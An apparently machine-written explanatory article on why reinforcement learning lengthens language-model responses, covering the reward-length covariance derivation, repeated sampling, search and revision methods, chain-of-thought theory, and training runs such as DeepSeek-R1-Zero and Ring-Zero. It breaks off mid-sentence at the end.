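# Test-time scaling as a consequence of reinforcement learning: response length, reward and what the evidence shows

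## Reinforcement learning, response length and test-time compute explained

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When developers apply it to language models on problems with checkable answers, the reward and the length of the model's responses often rise together. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its responses grew steadily longer.

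Longer responses take more computation to produce, so one explanation of the pattern is that training leads the model to use more computation on each problem, and that this raises accuracy. Other explanations attribute the growth in length to side effects of the training procedure or to habits the model already had. Choosing among them requires knowing how a training update affects length, which a reader can work out by hand in an idealized case.

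### Tokens, computation and scores

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it takes the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The process stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a cap on length, also called its budget (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). Response length is the number of tokens produced by then. DeepSeek set the cap at 32,768 tokens for most of its training run and at 65,536 afterwards. A response that reaches the cap before stating an answer normally receives no reward, so some long responses count as wrong regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

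A language model makes one pass through its network for each token it generates. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and uses 37 billion of them to produce each token. At roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, each token takes about 74 billion operations. A 500-token response therefore takes about 37 trillion operations, and a 10,000-token response about 740 trillion. The actual gap is somewhat wider because the model also uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when answering, and test-time scaling is the rise in accuracy that comes with more of it.

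Much of a long response is usually chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer. This working matters because the network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of calculation before producing each token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result to calculate later tokens.

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a base model, meaning its developers trained it only to predict the next token of existing text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a model continues text in the manner of its training data and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. It may still have learned a good deal of mathematics. Training it further with reinforcement learning requires a source of reward, and for mathematics and programming a rule can compute one, called a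 verifiable reward. DeepSeek gave a mathematical response 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if not, and ran programs against test cases. It added a second reward of equal weight for putting the chain of thought between set tags, and neither reward included a term for response length.

Accuracy figures come in several kinds. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, usually averaged over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

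$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a problem with a 10% success rate per attempt has a 57% chance of falling within eight attempts. Pass@k gives credit for a single correct answer among many wrong ones, and somebody who does not know the answer cannot pick it out. Majority voting needs no such knowledge: the model answers many times and the most frequent final answer wins. On AIME, a vote over 16 responses raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7%. A vote can also hurt. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

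A model uses more test-time compute when it samples many responses, which researchers call parallel compute, or when it generates a longer response, which they call sequential compute. As responses get longer during reinforcement learning, the model uses more sequential compute.

### One training step

At the start of each step, the current model samples a group of responses to each question in a batch. The literature calls this model the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 per step, for 10,400 steps. Because sampling involves chance, the 16 responses differ, and the update depends only on these differences. For example, one may include a check of a result where another goes straight to an answer.

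The checker then scores every response, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response did than expected. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the expectation from the group itself. For G responses to one question with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

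If one response in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, because the rarer outcome is always further from the mean. When all four are correct or all four are wrong, no response differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

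Liu and colleagues measured the pass@8 of several base models before any reinforcement learning, because a policy that never samples a correct answer to any question gives the algorithm no reward signal to amplify. All the models they tested sampled at least some correct answers.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict the final reward from a partial response. PPO can therefore compute a separate advantage for each token, but it requires training and storing another network that is usually about as large as the policy.

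Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable in their contexts, and the tokens of responses with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the changes small, clipping removes the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in one update, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response because the reward depends only on the end result, so a useful check and a pointless digression in the same correct response get equal credit.

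Length therefore changes only indirectly. A response is long because, at thousands of successive points, the sampling produced some other token than the end token. When the update favours the responses that scored well, it also favours whatever made them long or short. (Many implementations divide a response's loss by its number of tokens as well, which, Liu and colleagues argue, softens the penalty on long wrong responses.)

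### What an idealized update predicts

Imagine a policy with a separate parameter for every possible response to a prompt. An update could then raise one response without affecting the others, except that all the probabilities must still add up to one. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response y, $L(y)$ for its length and $R(y)$ for its reward, with bars for averages under the policy. In the idealized update, each probability changes in proportion to its own size and to the margin by which the response beats the average:

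$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-\bar R\bigr).$$

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, where it describes a population in which types that do better than average become more common. Here t is training time, scaled by the learning rate. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm based on the same equation.

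The expected length is $\bar L=\sum_y \pi(y)L(y)$. The length of any particular response never changes, so the expected length can move only through the probabilities:

$$\frac{d\bar L}{dt}=\sum_y L(y)\,\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y)-\bar R\bigr)=\overline{LR}-\bar L\,\bar R=\operatorname{Cov}(L,R).$$

The expected length of responses to a given prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance of length and reward among those responses. The same derivation works for any measurable feature of a response, such as its number of headings. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result in this general form and traces it to the Price equation of evolutionary biology.

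Take four equally likely responses to one problem, with lengths of 200, 300, 800 and 900 tokens. The average length is 550. If only the 800-token response is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the average of length times reward is 800/4 = 200, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)=200-550\times 0.25=+62.5,$$

and length grows. If only the 300-token response is correct, the covariance is 75 − 137.5 = −62.5, and length shrinks. A discrete step behaves in much the same way. With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts that the average in the first case will rise by 6.25 tokens, to 556.25; if one multiplies each probability by the exponential of 0.1 times the reward and rescales, the result is 556.4.

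For a reward of 1 or 0 the covariance has a more telling form. With p for the share of correct responses,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)=p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar L_{\text{correct}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}\bigr).$$

In the example where length grows, the correct response is 800 tokens long and the wrong ones average 467, a gap of 333, and 0.25 × 0.75 × 333 again gives 62.5. Length grows when correct responses are longer on average than wrong responses to the same problem. If the two averages are equal, length does not change, even while accuracy improves. For example, if the 200-token and 900-token responses are the correct ones, the covariance is zero. The factor p(1−p) is largest for problems the model solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which replaces this factor with its square root and gives very easy and very hard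 problems relatively more weight.

The prediction also applies to only one moment in training. As the policy changes, so do the responses it samples, and the covariance can grow, shrink or change sign. A change like this may explain a result in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the reward is based on how probable the model makes the reference answer. When the reward was the logarithm of that probability, chains of thought first became shorter, then recovered their length on problems with verifiable answers. The paper attributes the initial drop to a negative correlation between length and reward at the start of training. When the reward was the probability itself, it found no such correlation and no initial drop.

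The choice of training problems can affect response length just as much. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two runs that trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with the same algorithm. Responses grew longer when the model was trained on a mixture of two datasets, but their length collapsed when it was trained on only one of them. The covariance account would fit these results if longer responses were more often correct on the mixture and less often correct on the single dataset, but these runs alone do not establish that.

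### Why the prediction is a guide and not a law

Real networks share all their parameters across prompts and tokens, rather than having a separate parameter for each response. If an update makes "wait, let me check" more probable in one proof, it will probably do the same in other proofs, including some where checking doesn't help. Responses to a problem with a negative covariance can therefore get longer because of updates made on other problems.

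Even with a separate parameter for each response, ordinary gradient training departs from the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues show that the usual policy gradient multiplies each response's push by its own probability an extra time, so rare responses gain probability slowly. This can reverse the direction in which average length changes. Suppose the four responses above have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in order of length, and the 300-token and 900-token responses are correct. The covariance between reward and length is +15, which predicts growth. With the extra factor the rate is −1.3, because the common 300-token response gains probability faster than the rarer 900-token one.

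In practice, the idea seems to hold better for some quantities than for others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a model of 1.7 billion parameters, with rewards from a second, trained network rather than a checker. They altered that reward network in controlled ways and, before training began, computed the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. Across six of the eight altered networks, the covariance, with one fitted coefficient, accounted for 84% of the standardized change in length after 200 steps. In the other two, length kept growing until 48% and 30% of responses hit the limit, and the researchers excluded those runs under a rule they had fixed beforehand.

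Results are less encouraging for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A similar covariance formula predicts how entropy should change from step to step. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared these predictions with actual training and found generally weak rank correlations, perhaps partly because the derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than the runs used. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its own entropy result for a policy with one parameter per action, but cautions that the gradient term is much more complex for transformers, the networks behind language models. Length may be easier to predict than entropy, but the 84% figure comes from one small model and from learned rewards. For verifiable rewards, the sign of the covariance is probably more useful than its size.

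### Three meanings of "length correlates with reward"

The covariance in the derivation is calculated across the responses that one version of the model gives to one problem. People who say that length correlates with reward often mean a different comparison.

One correlation between response length and accuracy is across checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive points in one training run. Each data point is an average over many problems, and the correlation is positive whenever both length and accuracy rise during training. DeepSeek's plots show this correlation. Taken alone, it is weak evidence that longer responses cause higher accuracy, since anything else that rises during training will correlate with both.

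Response length and correctness can also be compared across problems for a fixed model, to see whether it tends to solve the problems that draw long responses. Difficulty confounds this comparison. The model tends to give long responses to hard problems and also to get them wrong, which pushes the correlation below zero even if every additional token helps.

Comparing sampled responses to the same problem holds difficulty fixed, so Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, separate this comparison from the one across problems.

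The three can differ in sign. Suppose a model writes four responses to an easy problem, of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and only the shortest is wrong. It also writes four responses to a hard problem, of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, and only the longest is right.

| Comparison | What the example shows | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Across samples, easy problem | covariance of +37.5 | positive |
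| Across samples, hard problem | covariance of +375 | positive |
| Across problems | 75% correct at 350 tokens on average, 25% correct at 3,500 | negative |
| Across checkpoints, after an idealized update | length and accuracy both rise | positive |

Pooling all eight responses is also misleading. The correct ones average 1,550 tokens and the wrong ones 2,300, so comparing only these averages makes longer responses look worse, even though the longer responses to each problem do better.

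The idealized update depends on the covariance between length and reward across samples, which is not necessarily positive. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that wrong responses were thousands of tokens longer than correct responses to the same problem. A single covariance also doesn't describe the whole relationship. Su and colleagues found that accuracy can rise with length up to a point and then fall, and *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy can depend on length mainly for problems of medium difficulty.

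Even comparing responses to the same problem does not establish the direction of causation. A response may be wrong because it ran long and errors accumulated, or it may have run long because an early step went wrong and the model kept trying to recover. The covariance and the idealized update are the same in both cases, but cutting the response short would help only in the first.

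## How models gain from more compute at answer time

An experimenter who sets the amount of computation can measure its effect on accuracy without having to guess whether a response's length caused its failure or the reverse. Researchers ran such experiments years before companies began training language models to write very long chains of thought. They first studied programs that play board games, and later language models that attempt a problem many times or revise their own answers.

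### Trading training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses the game Hex because a larger board makes it harder in a controlled way. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The experiments use AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests promising moves, and the search follows them several turns ahead to find a stronger move than the network would alone. AlphaZero is also a form of reinforcement learning, because the program uses this search to play against itself and the network learns from the games.

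Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved snapshots during training. Jones then played the snapshots against each other, with 1,024 matches per pair, to give each an Elo rating. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar growth with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

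The search had a fixed size of 64 nodes during training, but it can be a different size afterwards. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied it from 1 to 512 nodes and found that larger searches could make the same network much stronger. For a given rating, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. Jones was surprised that the two substituted for each other so easily, and suggests this is because search at test time has to improve the answer to only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

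Jones set the amount of training and the amount of search separately, so the experiment could distinguish the gains from each. When reinforcement learning lengthens a language model's responses, it changes both the model and the amount of compute the model uses to answer.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more computation with a language model is to have it attempt the same problem again. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, as well as on formal proofs and programming contests, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. They measured coverage, also called pass@k.

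Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But repeated sampling doesn't help when a model's chance of success is practically zero. Eight models from the Pythia family failed every programming contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

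Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts, so improvement continues for a long time but keeps slowing down. This is odd at first sight, because on any single problem the chance of failing k times in a row, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference by the mix of problems. After many attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a very small p. Suppose a benchmark's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

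$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred, even though each problem taken alone follows an exponential. The later gains in coverage therefore come mainly from problems on which correct answers are rare, and these are also the problems on which it is hardest to pick the correct answer out.

### Picking the right answer

For formal proofs, a proof checker picks out the correct answers, so higher coverage directly raises the score. Test suites do the same job for programs but are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, and that for 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

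Mathematics problems with a final answer usually have no checker outside of a benchmark, so choosing among responses requires another method. One option is a majority vote. Another is best-of-n, which uses a scoring model, a second network trained to judge responses, to score each of n responses and returns the one with the highest score. A weighted vote combines the two by adding up the scores of all responses that share a final answer and returning the answer with the highest total. If three responses end in 12 with scores of 0.4 each and one ends in 15 with a score of 0.9, best-of-n returns 15, but the weighted vote returns 12, with a total of 1.2.

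Brown and colleagues tested all three selection methods on the MATH benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the selection methods returned a wrong answer for more than half of the problems.

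Voting fails here because correct answers are too rare to win. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which describes choosing among 5,000 generated programs for each part of an informatics olympiad problem, makes the same point about hard problems. A scoring model can also fail, even if it is quite accurate. For example, if the scorer approves 95% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, and the language model solves a problem 1% of the time, then out of 10,000 responses the scorer will approve 95 correct ones and 198 wrong ones. Drawing more samples doesn't change this ratio, and it gives a flawed scorer more chances to rate a wrong response very highly. Theoretical work reviewed in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that drawing more samples doesn't necessarily improve best-of-n.

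Better scoring models should be able to pick out some of the correct answers that current ones miss. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on grade-school problems, and judged over 90% of them to be valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses.

### Step scores and revisions

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so a search can abandon a bad start early, whereas best-of-n scores only complete responses. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, built one without human labels by having the language model finish each partial solution many times and training the reward model to predict how often it would end correctly. They then used the scores to guide a beam search, which works as follows with 16 candidates and a width of 4.

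1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best 4.
3. The model writes 4 different next steps for each of these, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and branching until the solutions are complete, and a weighted vote picks the final answer.

A variant called lookahead search writes a few steps further before it scores a candidate, at a correspondingly higher cost.

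In tests of a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small compute budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for a given amount of compute. Snell and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of the scorer. Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

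In sequential revision, the model writes an answer, reads it and writes another, so that later attempts can build on earlier ones. Prompting alone did not produce useful revisions, so Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a correct one. They preferred wrong answers that closely resembled the correct one, to teach the model to edit its mistakes instead of starting over. The model's accuracy rose with each revision, even beyond the four in its training examples. However, it changed about 38% of correct answers to wrong ones at the next revision, so choosing from the whole series by vote or score worked better than taking the last answer. With answers chosen this way, sequential revisions narrowly outperformed the same number of parallel attempts.

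Whether sequential revision helps seems to depend on how the model was trained. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found no earlier work in which off-the-shelf models, without additional training, produced better answers by sequential revision than by parallel sampling, and observed that these models tend to keep repeating an answer. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that even for two models trained to write long chains of thought, asking for repeated revisions raised coverage much less than parallel sampling with the same number of tokens. Such models do much of their revision within the chain of thought, where they can check a step and try another approach before giving any answer.

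### Difficulty, and the comparison with a larger model

Snell and colleagues found that the best use of a compute budget depends on how hard the problem is for the model. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. Revisions worked best on easy problems when the whole budget went into one sequence of revisions, and on harder problems when it was split between sequential revisions and independent attempts. This is plausible if first attempts are usually close to right on easy problems but often take the wrong approach on hard ones.

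Choosing the method by difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 samples instead of 64 when searching. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty, which far outnumber the samples saved. The fourfold reduction therefore shows the possible gain if difficulty could be estimated with little computation.

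They also compared the small model, given extra test-time compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. For a fair comparison the two need equal total computation, including pretraining, the initial training on text. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, and answering takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can therefore use

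$$M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal compute at answer time, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M = 14, that is about 258 times when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79 and 16 times when R is 22. A developer who expects little use can spend the savings from a small model on very long or numerous attempts, and one who expects heavy use cannot.

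As expected, test-time compute worked better on easy and medium problems, especially when R was low, while the larger model usually worked better on the hardest problems or when R was high. In a later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The best method in that study depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that no single strategy is best everywhere.

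### What one long chain can do that many short ones cannot

All these methods work only if the model can produce a correct answer in the length available. For some problems it may not be able to, because its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential operations it can perform before each token. Suppose somebody shuffles a row of five cups n times, and the model has to give the final order without a chain of thought. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Complexity theorists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve this problem for every n.

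If the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, the task becomes easy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) can solve a problem with T(n) gates on inputs of length n, where T is a polynomial, then a transformer of constant depth can solve it with a number of chain-of-thought steps proportional to T(n). This holds even if the transformer stores its numbers at a fixed precision and the vectors that represent its tokens grow only with the logarithm of n.

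In the proof, each token of the chain is the output of one gate. The encoding of each position specifies which kind of gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, retrieves the two input values, and the next part of the layer computes the output. The model outputs this value as a token, so the next step can start from it and use the full depth of the network again.

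Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on such tasks. On a version of the cups problem, models without a chain of thought mostly stayed at around 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one of five numbers, while models with one solved it well. To check whether the chains helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back as input. On the three serial problems they tried, these models always did worse than models with a chain.

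The theorem has limits that matter for reading it as an account of real models:

- A few extra steps may add nothing. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of n, a circuit of fixed depth can try out all possible chains at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also found that logarithmic chains add little and linear ones add more. For a different formal setting, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even small increases in the number of steps strictly increase what transformers can compute.
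- The construction allows a different network for every input length, whereas a real model is one network for all of them.
- It shows that suitable parameters exist, and not that training will find them. The small transformers learned from chains that the researchers had designed by hand.

Parallel sampling does not get around the limit on depth. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a single chain of polynomial length can solve certain graph connectivity problems on which a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than chance. In the simplest case, the graph consists of two separate paths, given as a shuffled list of links, and the model has to find which of two endpoints is connected to a starting point. If it can follow only one link at a time and has to stop before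 halfway, it can only guess, and a majority vote over such guesses is still no better than chance.

They also trained small transformers on graphs with several junctions. A model trained only on shortest paths could not tell which branch to take at a junction and in effect chose at random, so with five stages its chance of finding the shortest path was 1 in 768. Finding that path with 90% probability would take nearly 1,800 samples, and each further stage quadruples that number. A model trained on full searches, including dead ends, found a valid path every time in a single, longer chain.

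Mirtaheri and colleagues then applied a simple form of reinforcement learning to a model trained on short chains. The model sometimes recovered from a wrong turn by backtracking, although its training examples contained no backtracking. They repeatedly trained it on its own correct chains, and after four rounds the share of valid solutions on three-stage graphs had risen from 21% to 92%, while the chains grew longer. Accuracy also improved at every fixed limit on length, so the gain did not come from additional tokens alone.

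The researchers built these graphs to favour long chains, and they caution that the best mixture may differ elsewhere. Some evidence comes from ordinary language models. On long tasks that require one simple step after another, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that majority voting improved results only marginally, far less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. The same paper notes that parallel sampling is much more competitive in mathematics. Parallel sampling can also be quicker, because a computer can generate many responses at once. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured a speed-up of 1.6 times at equal accuracy, although one long response needed fewer tokens.

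### OpenAI's two curves

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. The announcement plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute and, separately, against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both plots.

Sampling many responses in parallel improved results beyond what long chains achieved alone. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one response, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its score rose to 83% with a vote among 64 responses and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. In programming, the difficulty of choosing which responses to submit still limited scores. A version of o1 with further training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when OpenAI chose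 50 submissions per problem using tests and a scoring model, and would have scored 156 with submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor. If a gain of ten points takes ten times the compute, a gain of thirty points takes a thousand times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the coverage curves of Brown and colleagues also look roughly straight between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's curve is hard to distinguish from that of plain repeated sampling. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than repeated sampling. One reason to agree is that o1's curve shows pass@1, whereas coverage assumes perfect selection among the samples.

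OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so nobody outside the company can work out how much thinking time substitutes for a given amount of training, as Jones did for Hex. OpenAI also didn't explain how it varied the thinking time, or whether it stayed the same across the points of the training plot. If o1's responses grew longer during training, part of the rise in that plot is the effect of thinking time shown in the second plot. Response lengths from successive stages of training would help to settle this, but OpenAI didn't publish any. DeepSeek published them for R1-Zero the following year.

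## What training runs show about reward and length

Reward and response length rise together in the curves that DeepSeek published for R1-Zero, and several later runs showed the same pattern. In other runs, reward rose while responses stayed about the same length or became shorter. Any explanation of the longer responses has to account for these runs too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 and Open-Reasoner-Zero

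DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A short template told the model to write its reasoning before its answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers left out advice on how to reason so they could observe how the model changed by itself. As its AIME score rose, the model began writing hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem. DeepSeek attributes the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation, but length and accuracy also jumped when the company doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 of 10,400.

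DeepSeek measured accuracy on AIME but averaged response length over its training questions, which included code and logic as well as math. The two curves therefore show that accuracy and response length both rose over the same period, but not whether the model used the additional tokens on the AIME problems it learned to solve.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5 in a technical report in the same month as R1. The model had a different starting point, because Moonshot trained it on examples of long chains of thought before applying reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a context window (the question and response together) of up to 128,000 tokens. Its algorithm, a variant of online mirror descent, has no value model. Accuracy and response length again rose together, and length grew faster on harder benchmarks. Length grew even though Moonshot added a penalty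 on longer responses partway through training.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an open replication of the R1-Zero experiment, with published code, data and models. It used plain PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters, with a reward only for correct answers and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Benchmark scores and response length both increased. The 32-billion-parameter model outscored a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base, and took about a tenth as many training steps.

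Reward and length rose together in these three projects, which used different algorithms, so the pattern isn't limited to GRPO. It also isn't limited to base models, since Kimi k1.5 could already write long chains of thought when its reinforcement learning began.

### Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, which started from a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The training had several stages, the first of which resembles R1-Zero's training. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. The cap on response length started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

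Reward and length both increased steadily during the first 2,800 steps. Tang and colleagues then switched to harder problems, and both kept rising. At the end of this stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, above R1-Zero's 77.9%, and 84.2% on AIME 2026. A model with 104 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 65.3% on the 2026 problems.

However, the Ring-Zero researchers set out to make responses longer. They observed that base models tend to write short responses, so they chose a training loss that adds up the contributions of all tokens without dividing by the length of the response. A long correct response then affects the model more than a short correct one. Because of this loss and the widening cap, Ring-Zero is poor evidence that length grows without encouragement. It does provide good evidence that length and accuracy can keep rising together at a very large scale.

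Tang and colleagues also judged much of the added length to be useless. By the end of the first stage, the chains of thought contained redundant steps and circular arguments. To shorten them, the researchers did the following:

1. They had the trained model write several responses to each question and kept the shortest correct one.
2. They asked the model to identify redundant passages in that response, and removed them.
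3. They trained the original base model to imitate the shortened responses.

The resulting model scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, almost four points more than the model whose responses it had imitated. The improvement may not come from brevity, since training on only correct responses can itself improve accuracy. Still, the model kept its accuracy after learning from much tidier reasoning. A second stage of reinforcement learning, now with the loss divided by response length to prevent runaway growth in length, raised the score to 92.5%.

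In smaller experiments with the 104-billion-parameter model, responses sometimes grew longer with little or no gain in reward. Under one version of the format reward, responses kept getting longer while the reward did not improve. A different version, which got the model to stop properly, prevented this. In another comparison, raising the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but the reward only slightly higher.

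### Mathematics without longer responses

The clearest case of accuracy improving without responses getting longer comes from ordinary mathematics problems. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model, on 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. They used PPO with a 3,072-token cap and rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%.

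This was one of eight reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. The others used different questions, such as science questions from the web or requests from chatbot users, and some used a learned reward model instead of a checker. All eight raised the model's MATH500 score, to between 77.6% and 81.0%. The median response to these problems ranged from 433 to 557 tokens across the runs, compared with 466 for the base model. The typical response therefore grew by at most a fifth, and in some runs it became slightly shorter.

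Better formatting might explain such a result, because a base model can solve a problem but present its answer in a way the checker rejects. To test this, Yin and colleagues had another model classify the errors, then inspected the apparent formatting errors by hand. Formatting accounted for only 1.8 percentage points of the base model's errors. In the run with mathematics problems and the rule-based checker, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6%, while the model used roughly the same number of tokens.

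However, the run produced only about 61,000 responses, as many as R1-Zero produced in the first 120 steps, or about 1%, of its training. The curves might have looked different after a hundred times as much training.

The same experiments also show how much depends on the way researchers summarize length. On a benchmark of difficult chatbot requests, the base model's responses averaged 1,444 tokens, and those of the model trained on mathematics averaged 861. The median moved in the opposite direction, from 613 to 734. Responses that ran into the cap account for the difference. The base model reached the benchmark's cap of 4,096 tokens on 25.6% of requests, and the trained model on 3.2%. Taking the capped responses out of the averages leaves

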